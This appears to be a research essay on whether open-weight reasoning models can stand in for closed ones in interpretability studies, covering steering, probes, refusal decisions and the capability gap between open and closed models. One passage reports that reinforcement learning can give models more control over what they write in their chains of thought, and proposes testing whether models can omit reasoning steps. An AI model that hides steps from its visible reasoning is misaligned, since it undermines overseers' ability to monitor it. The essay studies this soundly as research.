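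This makes an older or weaker open model a doubtful proxy for how much a closed model depends on its written reasoning. A problem that takes R1-Distill-Llama-8B thousands of tokens might take a stronger model only a few, with the rest of the computation happening inside the network. Sentence-level importance scores could then be low because the model can solve the problem without those sentences. However, a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still use that reasoning when it does write it. Boppana and colleagues found both patterns in R1, depending on the questions.

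### The case for proxies

Open and closed reasoning models are still trained in broadly the same way, first on large amounts of text and then on reasoning, and developers reuse one another's published methods. Some findings seem to result from this shared approach more than from a particular company's data. For instance, a reward that depends only on the final answer does not directly train a model to stop writing once it has found that answer. We expect some unnecessary checking wherever developers use such a reward without also penalising length.

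gpt-oss provides the closest link to a closed system, because OpenAI trained it with techniques related to those behind o3. It also gives researchers a way to test whether habits found in R1's relatives are specific to DeepSeek. Most of its reflections repeated its previous answer, just as in the distilled models, so that habit is not peculiar to models that copied R1. Its decision to refuse formed more gradually, and there the distilled models look like the worse guide.

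But OpenAI could have used "related techniques" with different data, a different amount of reinforcement learning or a different base model, and any of these could change the internals. OpenAI has also released several generations of closed models since gpt-oss came out in August 2025, so evidence that gpt-oss resembles o3 would not automatically apply to GPT-6 Astra.

Open models are also close to closed ones in measured ability. Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago a public closed model first reached the best open model's score on a combined index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla, using other measures, puts the usual gap at about four months. The true gap may be larger, because companies can have stronger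 unreleased models.

Those figures describe the newest open models, but researchers have mostly studied the internals of older ones. R1 was 130 days behind closed models when DeepSeek released it in January 2025. By the same method, a closed model had reached R1's level about 27 months before December 2026. Most of the distilled models in these experiments are weaker than R1. The three-month lag is therefore a reason to study Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it gives little support to conclusions about today's closed models drawn from R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

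Even identical scores would not show that two models work the same way. If each solves 60 of 100 problems, they may have only 20 in common. Models that solve the same problems may also have learned to do so differently, for example by imitating a teacher or by trial and error. Venhoff and colleagues' distilled and Open-Reasoner-Zero models would look nearly equal on a benchmark, yet steering the base models recovered far more of the performance gap between base and reasoning models for one group than for the other.

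Perplexity might help researchers choose better proxies for closed models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports some of the company's internal measurements and proposes using perplexity to compare developers. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) calls this rare openness for a closed laboratory. If open developers measured their base models on the same text, researchers could pick an open model whose pretraining had reached a level similar to a closed model's, instead of relying on scores that also depend on later training. The match would still be rough, because models tokenize text differently and similar perplexity doesn't imply similar internals.

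### Tests that need the developer

Repeating an open-model experiment inside a closed reasoning model would directly test whether its finding holds there. The laboratories that build closed models have the activations, raw chains of thought and training checkpoints needed to do this. The next table lists some of the main findings and what researchers inside and outside those laboratories could test.

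| Finding in open models | What outsiders can test in a closed model | What the developer can test |
|---|---|---|
| A direction controls backtracking | How often any visible reasoning changes course | Whether steering along such a direction has more effect than random vectors |
| Probes can read whether an intermediate answer is right | Whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy | Whether a probe separates right and wrong attempts at the same problem |
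| Planning sentences strongly influence the answer | Which sentences of the prompt influence it | Whether resampling sentences of the raw chain gives the same ranking |
| The chain of thought can decide whether the model refuses | How often repeated requests get different decisions | Whether answers after one fixed chain agree more than answers across chains |
| Reinforcement learning leaves many stored weights unchanged | Nothing | Whether the sparsity remains in the more precise 32-bit weights |

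The tests in the middle column are weaker and address different claims. For example, an outsider can find that a closed model refuses a request half the time, but can't tell whether the outcome was settled in the first sentence of its reasoning or the last.

OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle helps only partly, by comparing effects of pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning that outsiders can't measure. Besides the perplexity result, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models better control over what they write in their chains of thought. Both measures concern what a model can do, so they don't identify the features or heads responsible.

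The second result suggests an experiment that uses only open models. Researchers could ask Open-Reasoner-Zero and its Qwen2.5 base models to leave a particular step out of their reasoning, and see whether reinforcement learning improves this control. They could then look for the internal change behind any improvement. If they found one, a closed laboratory could look for the same direction or set of heads in its own models.

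OpenAI could run the most informative comparison, because it has the weights of both gpt-oss and o3. It could use the same problems to build a backtracking direction in each model, steer both models, and publish how much backtracking changed alongside the effect of random vectors. This would test gpt-oss as a proxy for o3 on a specific mechanism, and OpenAI would not have to release o3's weights or raw chains of thought.
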